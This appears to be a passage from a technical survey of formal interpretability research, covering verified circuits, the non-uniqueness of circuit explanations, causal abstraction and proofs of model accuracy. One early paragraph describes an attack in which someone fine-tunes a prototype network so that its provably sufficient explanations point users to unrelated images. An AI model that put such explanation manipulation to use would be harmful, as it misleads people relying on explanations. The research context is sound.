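Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, extended the methods to networks that measure similarity in other ways. On the bird dataset, a PIP-Net, which is a newer design, needed 18 prototypes on average, compared with 314 for a ProtoPNet. PIP-Net has no negative weights and most of its weights are zero, so only a few prototypes can affect any class. But for two of the other designs, the methods that list pairs ran out of time on the bird dataset.

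Unlike a minimal sufficient reason, a latent explanation can differ between two networks with the same outputs, because it depends on each network's prototypes and weights. It still takes the similarity scores as given, as the earlier definitions took pixels as given. In the 2025 paper, Soria and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume the encoder is "a proper encoding of the input image". The proof does not cover why a region scored 8 for "royal beak", or whether a person would see a beak there.

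An attacker can deliberately violate that assumption. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes how someone with full access to a trained prototype network can fine-tune it to replace its prototypes with uninformative ones from images they choose. A latent explanation for the altered network could be provably sufficient and still point the user to pictures unrelated to the class.

### Circuits and patching as a test

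A circuit can include parts from any layer, so in principle it can cover the whole path from input to output. To find one, researchers represent the network as a graph $G$ of components, such as neurons or convolutional filters (small pattern detectors that scan an image), and look for a subgraph $C$ that produces the behaviour of interest.

Researchers use patching to test whether they have found a circuit. They run the circuit on an input and replace the activations of all other components, written $\overline{C}$. If the output stays the same, the circuit is sufficient for it. The replacements may be zeros, averages over many inputs, or activations from another input. Critics object that zeros are arbitrary and may be unlike any activations that occurred in training, which is the same problem that off-distribution inputs pose, but inside the network.

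Researchers usually run such tests on a sample of inputs, so a circuit that passes may fail on an input just beside them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof. Let $f_G(\mathbf{x})$ be the full network's output, and let $f_C(\mathbf{x} \mid \overline{C} = \alpha)$ be the output when the circuit runs on $\mathbf{x}$ and the other components have the values $\alpha$. A circuit is input-robust if

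$$\forall \mathbf{z} \in Z:\quad \lVert f_C(\mathbf{z} \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(\mathbf{z}) \rVert \le \delta .$$

Here, $Z$ contains every input within a small distance of some chosen examples, $\alpha$ is fixed (for instance at zero), and $\delta$ is the largest difference the researchers will tolerate. A circuit is patching-robust if, for each chosen example $\mathbf{x}_j$,

$$\forall \alpha \in H_{\overline{C}}(Z):\quad \lVert f_C(\mathbf{x}_j \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(\mathbf{x}_j) \rVert \le \delta ,$$

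where $H_{\overline{C}}(Z)$ contains every combination of values that the other components take on some input in $Z$. The first guarantee varies the input and fixes the patch, and the second does the reverse. The second closely resembles the definition of a sufficient set, with components in place of features.

Verifiers check properties of a single network, but these definitions compare two, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. To check input robustness, they give both halves the same input, fix the components outside the circuit at $\alpha$ in the copy, and have the verifier search for an input on which the two outputs differ by more than $\delta$. To check patching robustness, they give the copy the fixed example and the full network a varying input from $Z$. Extra connections carry the full network's activations for components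 outside the circuit into the copy. A version with three branches checks both properties at once.

### Four grades of minimality in a six-node network

The whole network is always a faithful circuit, so researchers look for small ones here too. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a six-node network. The network uses XOR, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so any value XORed with itself gives 0.

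$$v_1 = x_2, \qquad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \qquad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

The output is the XOR of all six nodes. Nodes 2 and 3 cancel out, as do nodes 4 and 5, which leaves $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful if the XOR of its own nodes equals $x_2$ on all four inputs.

| Grade | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | removing some particular node breaks it | $\{v_1, v_6\}$ |
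| locally minimal | removing any single node breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
| subset-minimal | no smaller part of it is faithful | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| cardinality-minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer nodes | $\{v_1\}$ |

Local minimality can wrongly suggest that a circuit needs all its nodes. Removing any one node from the circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ changes the output, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which is faithful on its own. Hadad and colleagues give $\{v_1,\dots,v_5\}$ as a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but by their definition it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five nodes breaks it.

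### Why the greedy search gets stuck

The standard search for circuits applies the deletion method to components instead of features. On the six-node network, it removes only $v_6$, whatever order it tries the nodes in. It returns five nodes when one would be enough, and repeating the search does not help.

For input features, one pass was enough because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Hadad and colleagues call this property monotonicity, and circuits can lack it. Here the circuit $\{v_1\}$ is faithful, but adding $v_2$ changes the output to $x_2 \oplus x_1$ and makes the circuit unfaithful. The search cannot get from five nodes to one without passing through unfaithful circuits, which it never accepts.

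They prove that the greedy search finds a subset-minimal circuit whenever the faithfulness test is monotonic, and they give conditions that make it monotonic. The circuit must be input-robust over $Z$ and at the same time robust to patches from a domain $Z'$ that contains $Z$. The activations must also be "closed under concatenation", which means that if we combine some components' values from one input in $Z'$ with other components' values from another, some single input in $Z'$ must produce the whole combination.

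That last condition is strict, and the six-node network does not meet it. Suppose we patch the nodes outside the circuit with their values from any one other input. Then $\{v_1\}$ passes the test, because the values of nodes 2 to 6 cancel whichever input they come from. But $\{v_1, v_2\}$ fails, because $v_2$ comes from one input and $v_3$ from another, and they no longer cancel if $x_1$ differs between the two. No single input gives $v_2 = 0$ and $v_3 = 1$. The neurons in an ordinary trained network also all respond to the same input, so many combinations of their values never occur together.

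We could make the test monotonic by letting each node outside the circuit take its value from a different input. The only faithful circuits would then be $\{v_1,\dots,v_5\}$ and the whole network, since any of the first five nodes could change the output if left outside. This stricter test would give a single minimal faithful circuit, but one that includes nearly the entire network.

For monotonic tests, Hadad and colleagues also prove a counterpart to the link between minimal reasons and contrastive explanations. A blocking set is a set of components whose removal from the full network makes it unfaithful. The smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set is a cardinality-minimal circuit. If we know only some of the blocking sets, the same calculation gives a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. In experiments on single images of digits, with blocking sets of up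 to three neurons, some of the greedy circuits matched this limit.

### Copying $x_2$ or recovering it from $x_1$

The six-node network has five subset-minimal circuits: $\{v_1\}$ and the four pairs that combine $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$. The circuit $\{v_1\}$ copies $x_2$, while $\{v_2, v_4\}$ computes $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2)$, which equals $x_2$. Like P and Q, these two circuits compute the same function with different algorithms, but here both are parts of one network. Both are exactly faithful on every input and remain faithful under patching from any single other input.

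It is tempting to say that $v_1$ does the real work while the other nodes cancel out. But if we set aside $v_2$ and $v_4$ instead, the remaining nodes also cancel out:

$$v_1 \oplus v_3 \oplus v_5 \oplus v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) \oplus 0 = 0 .$$

Nothing in the network shows which group produces the output and which is redundant, and changing individual nodes does not settle the question either. Flipping $v_2$ flips the output, so $\{v_1\}$ is not the whole mechanism. Flipping $v_1$ also flips the output, which rules out $\{v_2, v_4\}$ as the whole mechanism. The network computes all six nodes and combines them, and each minimal circuit would be enough if the rest were absent or cancelled out.

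Minimising cardinality selects $\{v_1\}$, which is reasonable if the reader wants a short description of the function, but it is not evidence that the network relies on $v_1$ more than on $v_2$. So if we prove that a circuit is faithful and minimal, we can call it a mechanism, but not "the" mechanism. We need experiments to find out how many such rivals a trained network contains. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, observe that the field has "no precise notion of a valid interpretation", and they study when two models share an interpretation.

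### Sampled and verified circuits compared

Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on four small networks. Three classify images from MNIST (digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The fourth, TaxiNet, predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of the runway. They ran the greedy search on at least 100 batches of three images per dataset. One version accepted a removal if the circuit's score for the correct class (or its predicted value, for TaxiNet) stayed within $\delta$ of the network's on the three images. The other accepted a removal if a verifier proved that this held for every input in a small neighbourhood of those images. Both versions set the removed components to zero.

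| Dataset | Components in the network | Sampled circuit: size | Sampled circuit: robust | Verified circuit: size | Verified circuit: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled searches took less than a third of a second on average. All the verified circuits were robust, which the search guarantees by rejecting any removal that the verifier cannot certify. The informative results are how often the sampled circuits failed and how few extra components the verified circuits needed. On CIFAR-10, for example, the verified circuits had on average fewer than three more filters than the sampled ones.

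However, the share of sampled circuits that count as robust depends on the criterion. A circuit fails the main test if its score drifts too far, even if it still picks the right class. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues also tried a criterion that requires the winning class to keep half its lead over the runner-up. Under that criterion, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust, and they contained 5.2 neurons on average, compared with 12.0 for the verified ones.

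The guarantee also requires larger circuits as the neighbourhood grows. When each MNIST pixel could vary by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the verified circuits grew from 15.8 neurons to 28.8 of the network's 34, and none of the sampled circuits was robust. A circuit with 85% of the neurons does little to narrow down where the computation happens.

### What a patch from the same neighbourhood leaves in place

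In the patching experiments, the circuits that the researchers found by patching with zeros were robust in 38% to 58% of cases, and those found with averages in 33% to 63%. These figures exclude cases in which the verifier ran out of time, which happened in 31% of cases on CIFAR-10. The verified circuits were again always robust and about as large as the others. On CIFAR-10, where $\delta$ was much smaller than in the input test, they contained an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes to find.

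But these patches are milder than the usual ones. They come from images almost identical to the one under test, so the components outside the circuit keep nearly their original values. If those components detect the loop of a 9, their patched values still encode it. A circuit can therefore pass even when the network's output depends heavily on components outside it. The circuit sizes on MNIST are consistent with this: verified circuits had 11.3 neurons when the patches came from images within 0.005 of the original, and 23.2 when the distance was 0.05.

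In one run of a related experiment, the search returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues left out of their results because it met the requirement "vacuously". With an empty circuit, every component takes its value from the neighbouring image, so the output is the full network's output for that image. If that output varies by less than $\delta$ across the neighbourhood, the empty circuit is provably faithful and no circuit can be smaller, yet it explains nothing about how the network recognises the digit. Patches from images of other digits would remove the information that these patches leave in place, and would probably have exposed the problem.

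### A stable circuit and an altered language model

The networks in these tests have between 8 and 72 components. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, and their overview lists transformers, the architecture of language models, among the major challenges. Other researchers have worked with larger models by proving something different or changing the model.

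Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that a circuit stays the same if someone edits the set of examples used to find it. They run an existing search method many times, each time after deleting every example with probability $p$. A component counts as certified if the search includes it, or excludes it, in more than a share $\tau$ of runs, after allowing for sampling error. With a chosen level of confidence, that decision then survives any

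$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples. With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, for instance, $r$ is 5. The method works with any search algorithm, so it scales to large image classifiers and to GPT-2 Small, an early language model, where the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges at equal or better accuracy. But stability is not faithfulness. On the six-node network, a search that always returned $\{v_2, v_4\}$ would be perfectly stable, and so would one that always returned the useless $\{v_6\}$.

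In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a circuit in a language model of GPT-2 Small's size, but first had to rebuild part of the model. The task was to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. Somani removed a standard operation that rescales the activations, replaced two attention heads (components that move information between words) with short symbolic programs, and retrained only the parameters attached to those programs. The final circuit has three connections and uses one of the two programs. The software proved in about 67 seconds that the circuit chooses the right mark for all 1,280 prompts on a fixed list, and that each connection is necessary within the circuit.

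The proof is correct about the circuit, but the model could do the task almost as well without the part of the circuit that selects the quotation mark. When Somani switched off both of the original heads before installing the programs, the model still chose correctly for 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it already had another way to reach the answer. The same was true of the finished model without its programs. In earlier attempts, Somani had retrained the whole model around the programs. It answered correctly, but removing both programs did not change its answers.

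Somani also searched for circuits in the model before installing any programs. For a similar task with brackets, one circuit was right on all 512 prompts used to find it and on 255 of 256 new ones. Only a circuit with all 144 of the model's attention heads was right on every new prompt in the final test. Somani says that the verified circuit belongs to a "calibrated artifact, not the unmodified model", and that the proof covers only the listed prompts. The solver found a counterexample for a prompt outside the list.

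## Many circuits that explain the same behaviour

The six-node XOR network had five minimal circuits, but Hadad and colleagues had designed it by hand. To find out whether ordinary training also produces such ambiguity, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations and test each one. They were testing for identifiability. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can single out one set of parameter values. By analogy, a network's explanation is identifiable if only one candidate meets the stated criteria.

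### Every explanation of a small XOR network

Méloux and colleagues' first network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it learned XOR perfectly. Researchers usually explain such a network either by finding a circuit and then interpreting its parts, or by choosing an algorithm and then searching the network for the neurons that carry it out. The team tried both approaches.

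To find circuits, the researchers ran every possible part of the network with the other neurons and connections removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error, and then described each neuron in them as a logic gate. An activation can be any number, so each description needs a threshold above which the activation counts as 1, and a gate that computes the neuron's 0s and 1s from those of the previous layer. The circuits had an average of 536 such interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

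We can see where these numbers come from in a circuit whose 24 interpretations they list in full. It belongs to another XOR network and has two neurons in each hidden layer. Both first-layer neurons have their highest activation when both inputs are 0 and their lowest when both are 1. With a high threshold, such a neuron is 1 only if both inputs are 0. With a low threshold, it is 1 unless both inputs are 1. One of the two neurons needs the high threshold and the other the low one, but either can take either role. The second layer then allows three readings:

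| Left neuron is 1 if | Right neuron is 1 if | Output neuron |
|---|---|---|
| the inputs are equal | at most one input is 1 | negates the left neuron |
| the inputs are equal | exactly one input is 1 | negates the left neuron, or copies the right one |
| both inputs are 1 | exactly one input is 1 | copies the right neuron |

Two choices for the first layer and three for the second make six ways to assign 0s and 1s to the neurons. Each assignment is compatible with four sets of gates, whose outputs differ only for combinations of values that never occur. In the middle row, for example, the left and right neurons always have opposite values, so negating one gives the same result as copying the other.

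These two descriptions still differ on which neuron the output depends on, much as P and Q differ in which feature they use. An experimenter could test them by patching only one of the neurons. The total of 45,000 therefore probably includes many interpretations that further experiments would rule out.

### Swapping values between two runs

The algorithm-first strategy relies on experiments of this kind. Suppose we suspect that a network computes XOR by first computing $u = x_1 \vee x_2$ and $w = \neg(x_1 \wedge x_2)$, then returning $u \wedge w$. We run it on a source input, (1,1), where $u$ is 1, and record the activations of the neurons that we think hold $u$. Then we run it on a base input, (0,0), and replace those neurons' activations with the recorded ones. In the algorithm, changing $u$ to 1 while $w$ stays at 1 makes the output 1, even though XOR is 0 for both inputs. If the neurons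 hold $u$, the network must also output 1.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all pairs of base input $b$ and source input $s$ for which the algorithm $A$ and the network $N$ agree after such a swap:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|B|^2}\sum_{b,s \in B} \mathbb{1}\big[\,A_{u \leftarrow u(s)}(b) = N_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\,\big] .$$

Here, $B$ is the set of inputs and $V$ is the group of neurons that supposedly holds $u$. An IIA of 1 for every variable is much stronger evidence than equal outputs, because the swaps create combinations of internal values that no single input produces.

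Even so, more than one explanation met the criterion. In their first network, Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms and found perfect alignments for both, at a total of 159 locations. A location specifies which neurons hold each variable and which activations count as 0 or 1. For the other XOR network, they wrote out 56 formulas for XOR and found perfect alignments for four.

Larger networks had far more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect locations from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect location, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true numbers are higher because the search skipped circuits that used most of the network.

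However, networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, with a clear decline up to four gates. A network that learns more tasks may have less room for redundant ways to compute the same answer. Language models learn many tasks, so we cannot simply extrapolate to them from networks trained on XOR alone.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and examined its last few layers, which were small enough for a full search. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduced what those layers do. Combining any of these with all of the earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so it has at least 3,209 too.

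### Mappings that do the algorithm's work

Large networks seldom represent a variable in a few dedicated neurons. Researchers therefore apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations and look for the variable among the resulting values. They swap some of these values between runs and convert the result back into activations. The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation, but causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, does not require it to be linear.

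Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test is uninformative without such a restriction. If any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves the task. The theorem requires at most countably many inputs and a network large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. It also requires that no layer lose information about the input and that every layer have some activations that lead to each possible output.

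The last two conditions roughly explain why. If a layer's activations identify the input, the map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable from them. After the swap, the inverse map can produce activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to preserve the input and convert the new activations into an output.

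The condition about losing information excludes some networks. Take $N_Q$, one of the tiny networks that compute "$x_1$ or $x_2$", and suppose its hidden layer holds $x_2$ and $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. These values are 1 and 0 for both (0,1) and (1,1). Suppose the algorithm being tested works like P, with "$x_2$ and not $x_1$" as an intermediate step. If (0,0) is the base input, inserting this step's value from (0,1) must give the output 1, and inserting it from (1,1) must give 0. No map, however flexible, can distinguish identical activations, so $N_Q$ fails the test. Transformers rarely fail for this reason. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost surely loses no information about its input, if we ignore rounding.

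They tested the theorem on Pythia, a family of open language models, using the indirect object identification task. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second name, then returns the other one. With flexible maps, the IIA was 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

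Such maps failed on test sentences with names absent from the maps' training data, so a test on new names would expose this kind of false alignment. In another experiment, on a small network that compares pairs of inputs, the IIA of one proposed algorithm stayed near 50% even with flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps still being too simple. So the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it or that it will work on new data.

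Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, they came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. This is some reason to prefer linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot make the argument formal. Linear maps would also miss information that networks store in nonlinear form, which other studies have found.

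### 7,561 claims about one task in GPT-2 Small

Indirect object identification is also a standard task for circuit research on GPT-2 Small. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used it to ask whether two competent analysts would report the same thing about the same model. The question matters in the European Union because the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of their algorithms.

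An analyst searching for a circuit has to decide how to score connections, what to put in place of the removed ones, how to measure the circuit's success and how much success is enough. Mahale took all the options from published software, fixed the analysis plan in advance, and tried 15,840 combinations of settings. In 8,279 cases, no circuit met the required threshold. In the other 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into a claim about its main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (small, medium or large).

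The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs of settings. The most common claim (41.1% of the total) attributes the behaviour to a large circuit in the early layers, and the next (28.5%) to a small circuit in the late layers. The table shows that much of the disagreement came from circuit size.

| Circuits compared | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| all settings | 73.2% |
| same measure of success | 59.4% |
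| same number of connections | 27.5% |
| same number, and size left out of the claim | 27.1% |
| random circuits, same number | 42.3% |
| random circuits, same number, and size left out | 38.2% |

The claims from the searches agreed more often than those from random circuits, which shows that the searches found something real. But analysts who found circuits of the same size would still disagree in more than a quarter of cases about where in the model the behaviour takes place.

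The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections. The overlap was low partly because the circuits varied in size from 10 to 10,000 connections. Almost one pair in five consisted of a circuit of 10 and a circuit of 10,000, which can overlap by at most 0.1%. On average, the overlap was about 45 times what random circuits of the median size would have.

Many of the circuits also did the task badly, with accuracy ranging from about 51% to 95% depending on size. About half of the claims came from settings that scored a circuit by how much its removal harmed the model, and this rule rejected almost nothing. A circuit can pass such a test without being able to do the task alone, and two circuits that do different fractions of the task are not rival explanations of the whole task. The study is therefore strong evidence that published methods disagree, but weaker evidence that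 GPT-2 Small has many complete circuits for this task. Mahale stresses that the study covers one model and one task, and a replication on a Pythia model is planned.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the method fixed and changed the inputs. Their main task is pure copying. The prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a mixed condition. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for 75 circuits in total.

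The circuits looked specialised. In every model, circuits for the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits for different bands, and larger models seemed to have more connections that served only one band. But in the largest model, even circuits from repeated extractions for a single band shared only 21% to 27% of their connections.

To find out whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found for only one band. These extra connections raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, which suggests they were not specialised. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to nearly match the accuracy of a full circuit. A smaller experiment with subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

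They also ran interchange interventions on the full models, inserting the internal state from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. The researchers call the apparent specialisation a phantom and conclude that the search method samples from a large set of circuits that do the same thing.

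Whole circuits are not quite interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits extracted from rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts with common words, while circuits extracted from common words were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. That seems plausible, since the difference did not recur in the agreement task, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger.

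A score can also hide how much circuits differ. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit contains at least one of them. In the largest model, keeping only the connections common to all five conditions gave an accuracy of just 12%. The looser rule added 85 percentage points because it restored connections that the search had never selected.

### Whether the two results conflict

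| | Mahale | Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 Small | five Pythia models |
| What varied | the analyst's settings | the words in the prompts |
| What was compared | claims derived from circuits | how well circuits and their parts work on other prompts |
| Accuracy of the circuits | about 51% to 95% | at least 80% of the full model's, above 70 million parameters |

The results are mostly compatible. If a model has several routes to an answer, two circuits can work equally well and still lead an analyst to name different layers. This is still a problem for documentation, because a regulator would receive two contradictory statements, each based on a working circuit.

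The main disagreement is about whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. Mahale rejected the possibility that all the circuits were versions of one mechanism because their Cohen's kappa was close to zero, at 0.015. Cohen's kappa measures how often two circuits agree about which examples they get right, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

A low kappa is weak evidence against a common mechanism. It shows that the circuits make different mistakes, and these may only reflect which spare connections the search happened to remove. Two circuits that are each right on 90% of examples, with unrelated errors, agree on 82% of examples and still have a kappa of zero. Makou and colleagues report almost exactly this pattern for circuits they consider interchangeable. In models above 70 million parameters, their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, yet kappa was near zero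 for circuits from the same band.

However, the evidence for a single mechanism is incomplete. To check that their tests could detect real differences, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the prompt's first word. Circuits for one rule worked almost perfectly on new samples for the same rule, but the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This is a useful check, but the two rules require different answers. Circuits that reach the same answers by different algorithms, like P and Q, would pass the same transfer test. The interchange interventions are better evidence because they test internal states, but they were performed on the full model, not on the individual circuits.

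A more direct comparison would apply the transfer and interchange tests to the circuits in Mahale's grid that do the task well. If the circuits passed, the variation in claims would mostly come from how analysts describe them. If they failed, GPT-2 Small would probably have several mechanisms for naming the indirect object.

The number of sufficient circuits may vary from one question to the next, even within a model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes experiments on language models from three families that tested every subset of the neuron groups reported as explanations for the models' answers. Often, more than one subset was sufficient. Alternatives were more common when the model was less confident in its answer.

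### Three views of what an explanation should achieve

Researchers often write as if there were only one explanation to find. Méloux and colleagues list papers that describe discovering "the circuit" for a task. Some uses of explanations seem to require agreement. Mahale writes, "An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion," and proposes a rule that a provider may file a claim only if a large enough share of the defensible settings lead to it. For GPT-2 Small, the most common claim had a 41.1% share, and even the loosest version of the rule requires 80%.

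This rule is vulnerable to Goodhart's law. All 2,067 settings that led to circuits of 10,000 connections gave the same claim, so a provider who declared only those would pass. Random circuits of that size would pass too, because they touch every component of the model and so always produce the same claim. Mahale requires a citation for every setting, which would prevent some abuse, but someone would still have to check for settings the provider left out.

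Stricter criteria could also produce agreement. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest circuit solves the problem, since one extra node is a poor reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They suggest that an explanation should account for all the network's states and justify every part it leaves out. In the six-node network, a stricter patching test left only one minimal circuit, but that circuit contained five of the six nodes, so it simplified the network very little.

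On the pragmatic view, uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation lets us predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. They also describe a dispute about a method that may activate normally dormant pathways in the network. The method's defenders replied that its explanations still predict and control the output, but that reply is enough only if prediction and control are all we want from an explanation.

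That is enough for many engineering purposes. But backup routes, like the one Somani found for closing quotations, can undermine control too, so someone who wanted to remove a dangerous ability would need to know about all of them. Prediction is also not enough for an auditor who asks whether a bank's model used a forbidden feature.

The third option is to decide first when two explanations count as the same. Sun and Toneva define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Under this definition, researchers compare two families of implementations instead of two individual circuits. The definition still faces the problem that Sutter and colleagues raised, because it depends on which mappings between algorithm and network are permitted. If every mapping is permitted, the families become too large to tell interpretations apart.

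Their test compares the interpretations of two models without requiring anyone to state the algorithm. It creates variants of each model by altering components outside the model's circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. It then checks whether a model's internal activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, where "closer" means that a linear function converts one set into the other with less error. The score is near 1 if neither is consistently closer, as should happen when both models have the same interpretation, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

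Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with a known answer, checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-built transformers that used six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Pairs of models with the same procedure scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures, so the score also reflects how closely two different algorithms are related.

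On indirect object identification, scores between GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This was expected, because earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. But models in the same family also have similar designs and training data, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

The test also requires a circuit as input, because the circuit determines which components the test may alter. Sun and Toneva used published circuits. Another defensible analysis might put the circuit in different layers, as often happened in Mahale's experiment on the same task. The test would then create different variants and might give a different result on whether two models work the same way.

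## Accuracy proofs that depend on how the network works

If many circuits reproduce a network's behaviour, we need some other way to judge an account of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed using the account to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all possible inputs, and judging the account by how much it shortens the proof. The bound is only about outputs, so it holds for any network that computes the same function. But a proof that avoids checking every input has to use something about the network's parameters, and a researcher who knows how the parameters work together can find a shorter proof.

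### Picking the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their accuracy averaged 99.92%. The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but it becomes infeasible for longer inputs. For 20 numbers instead of four, it would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

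To find shorter proofs, the researchers studied the parameters. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the number one below it, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to the attention they receive, and their order has little effect.

The researchers turned this knowledge into programs that compute a lower bound on accuracy from the parameters. A general argument shows that such a program never returns more than the true accuracy, for any network. The full proof consists of this argument and a record of the program's run, so its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

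| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| run the network on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| check only inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| also treat all numbers well below the largest alike | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| also approximate the attention scores | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

We can see why three different numbers are enough if we ignore their order. Suppose the largest number is $m$, the last is $q$, and the other two are $a$ and $b$. The attention head averages the contributions of the four numbers. If we multiply by the total attention, the average becomes a sum, so a wrong answer beats $m$ only if $c + h(a) + h(b) > 0$, where $c$ and $h$ depend on $m$, $q$ and the wrong answer. But

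$$c + h(a) + h(b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[c + 2h(a)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[c + 2h(b)\big] .$$

Each bracket is the same quantity for an input in which $a$ or $b$ appears twice. If the network gets both of those inputs right, both brackets are negative, so it must also get the mixed input right. The full proof deals with order by assuming the worst arrangement. For 20 numbers, it guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

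The 70.2% proof uses the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size. Instead of checking every number well below the largest, it assumes the most harmful one. It counts inputs as errors if the second-largest number is too close to the largest, although the network usually gets them right. The last proof replaces the table of attention scores with a simple approximation and assumes the worst case for the remainder. This saves little computation here, but the computation needed for the attention step grows more slowly as networks get larger.

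### Faithful accounts and tighter bounds

The approximation fits some of the 151 networks better than others. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same length, a better fit went with a tighter bound. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, fit accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. They conclude that more faithful understanding leads to tighter bounds. The link comes partly from the method itself, because whatever the approximation leaves out enters the proof as a worst-case error. The bound therefore measures how closely an account fits the parameters, which a test of outputs cannot do.

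Across all 102 of their proof strategies, the relationship was reversed, and proofs that used more understanding had weaker bounds. This was because the researchers used that understanding to shorten the proofs, and shortening a proof weakens its bound. We therefore have to judge an account of the network by both the length of its proof and the strength of its bound.

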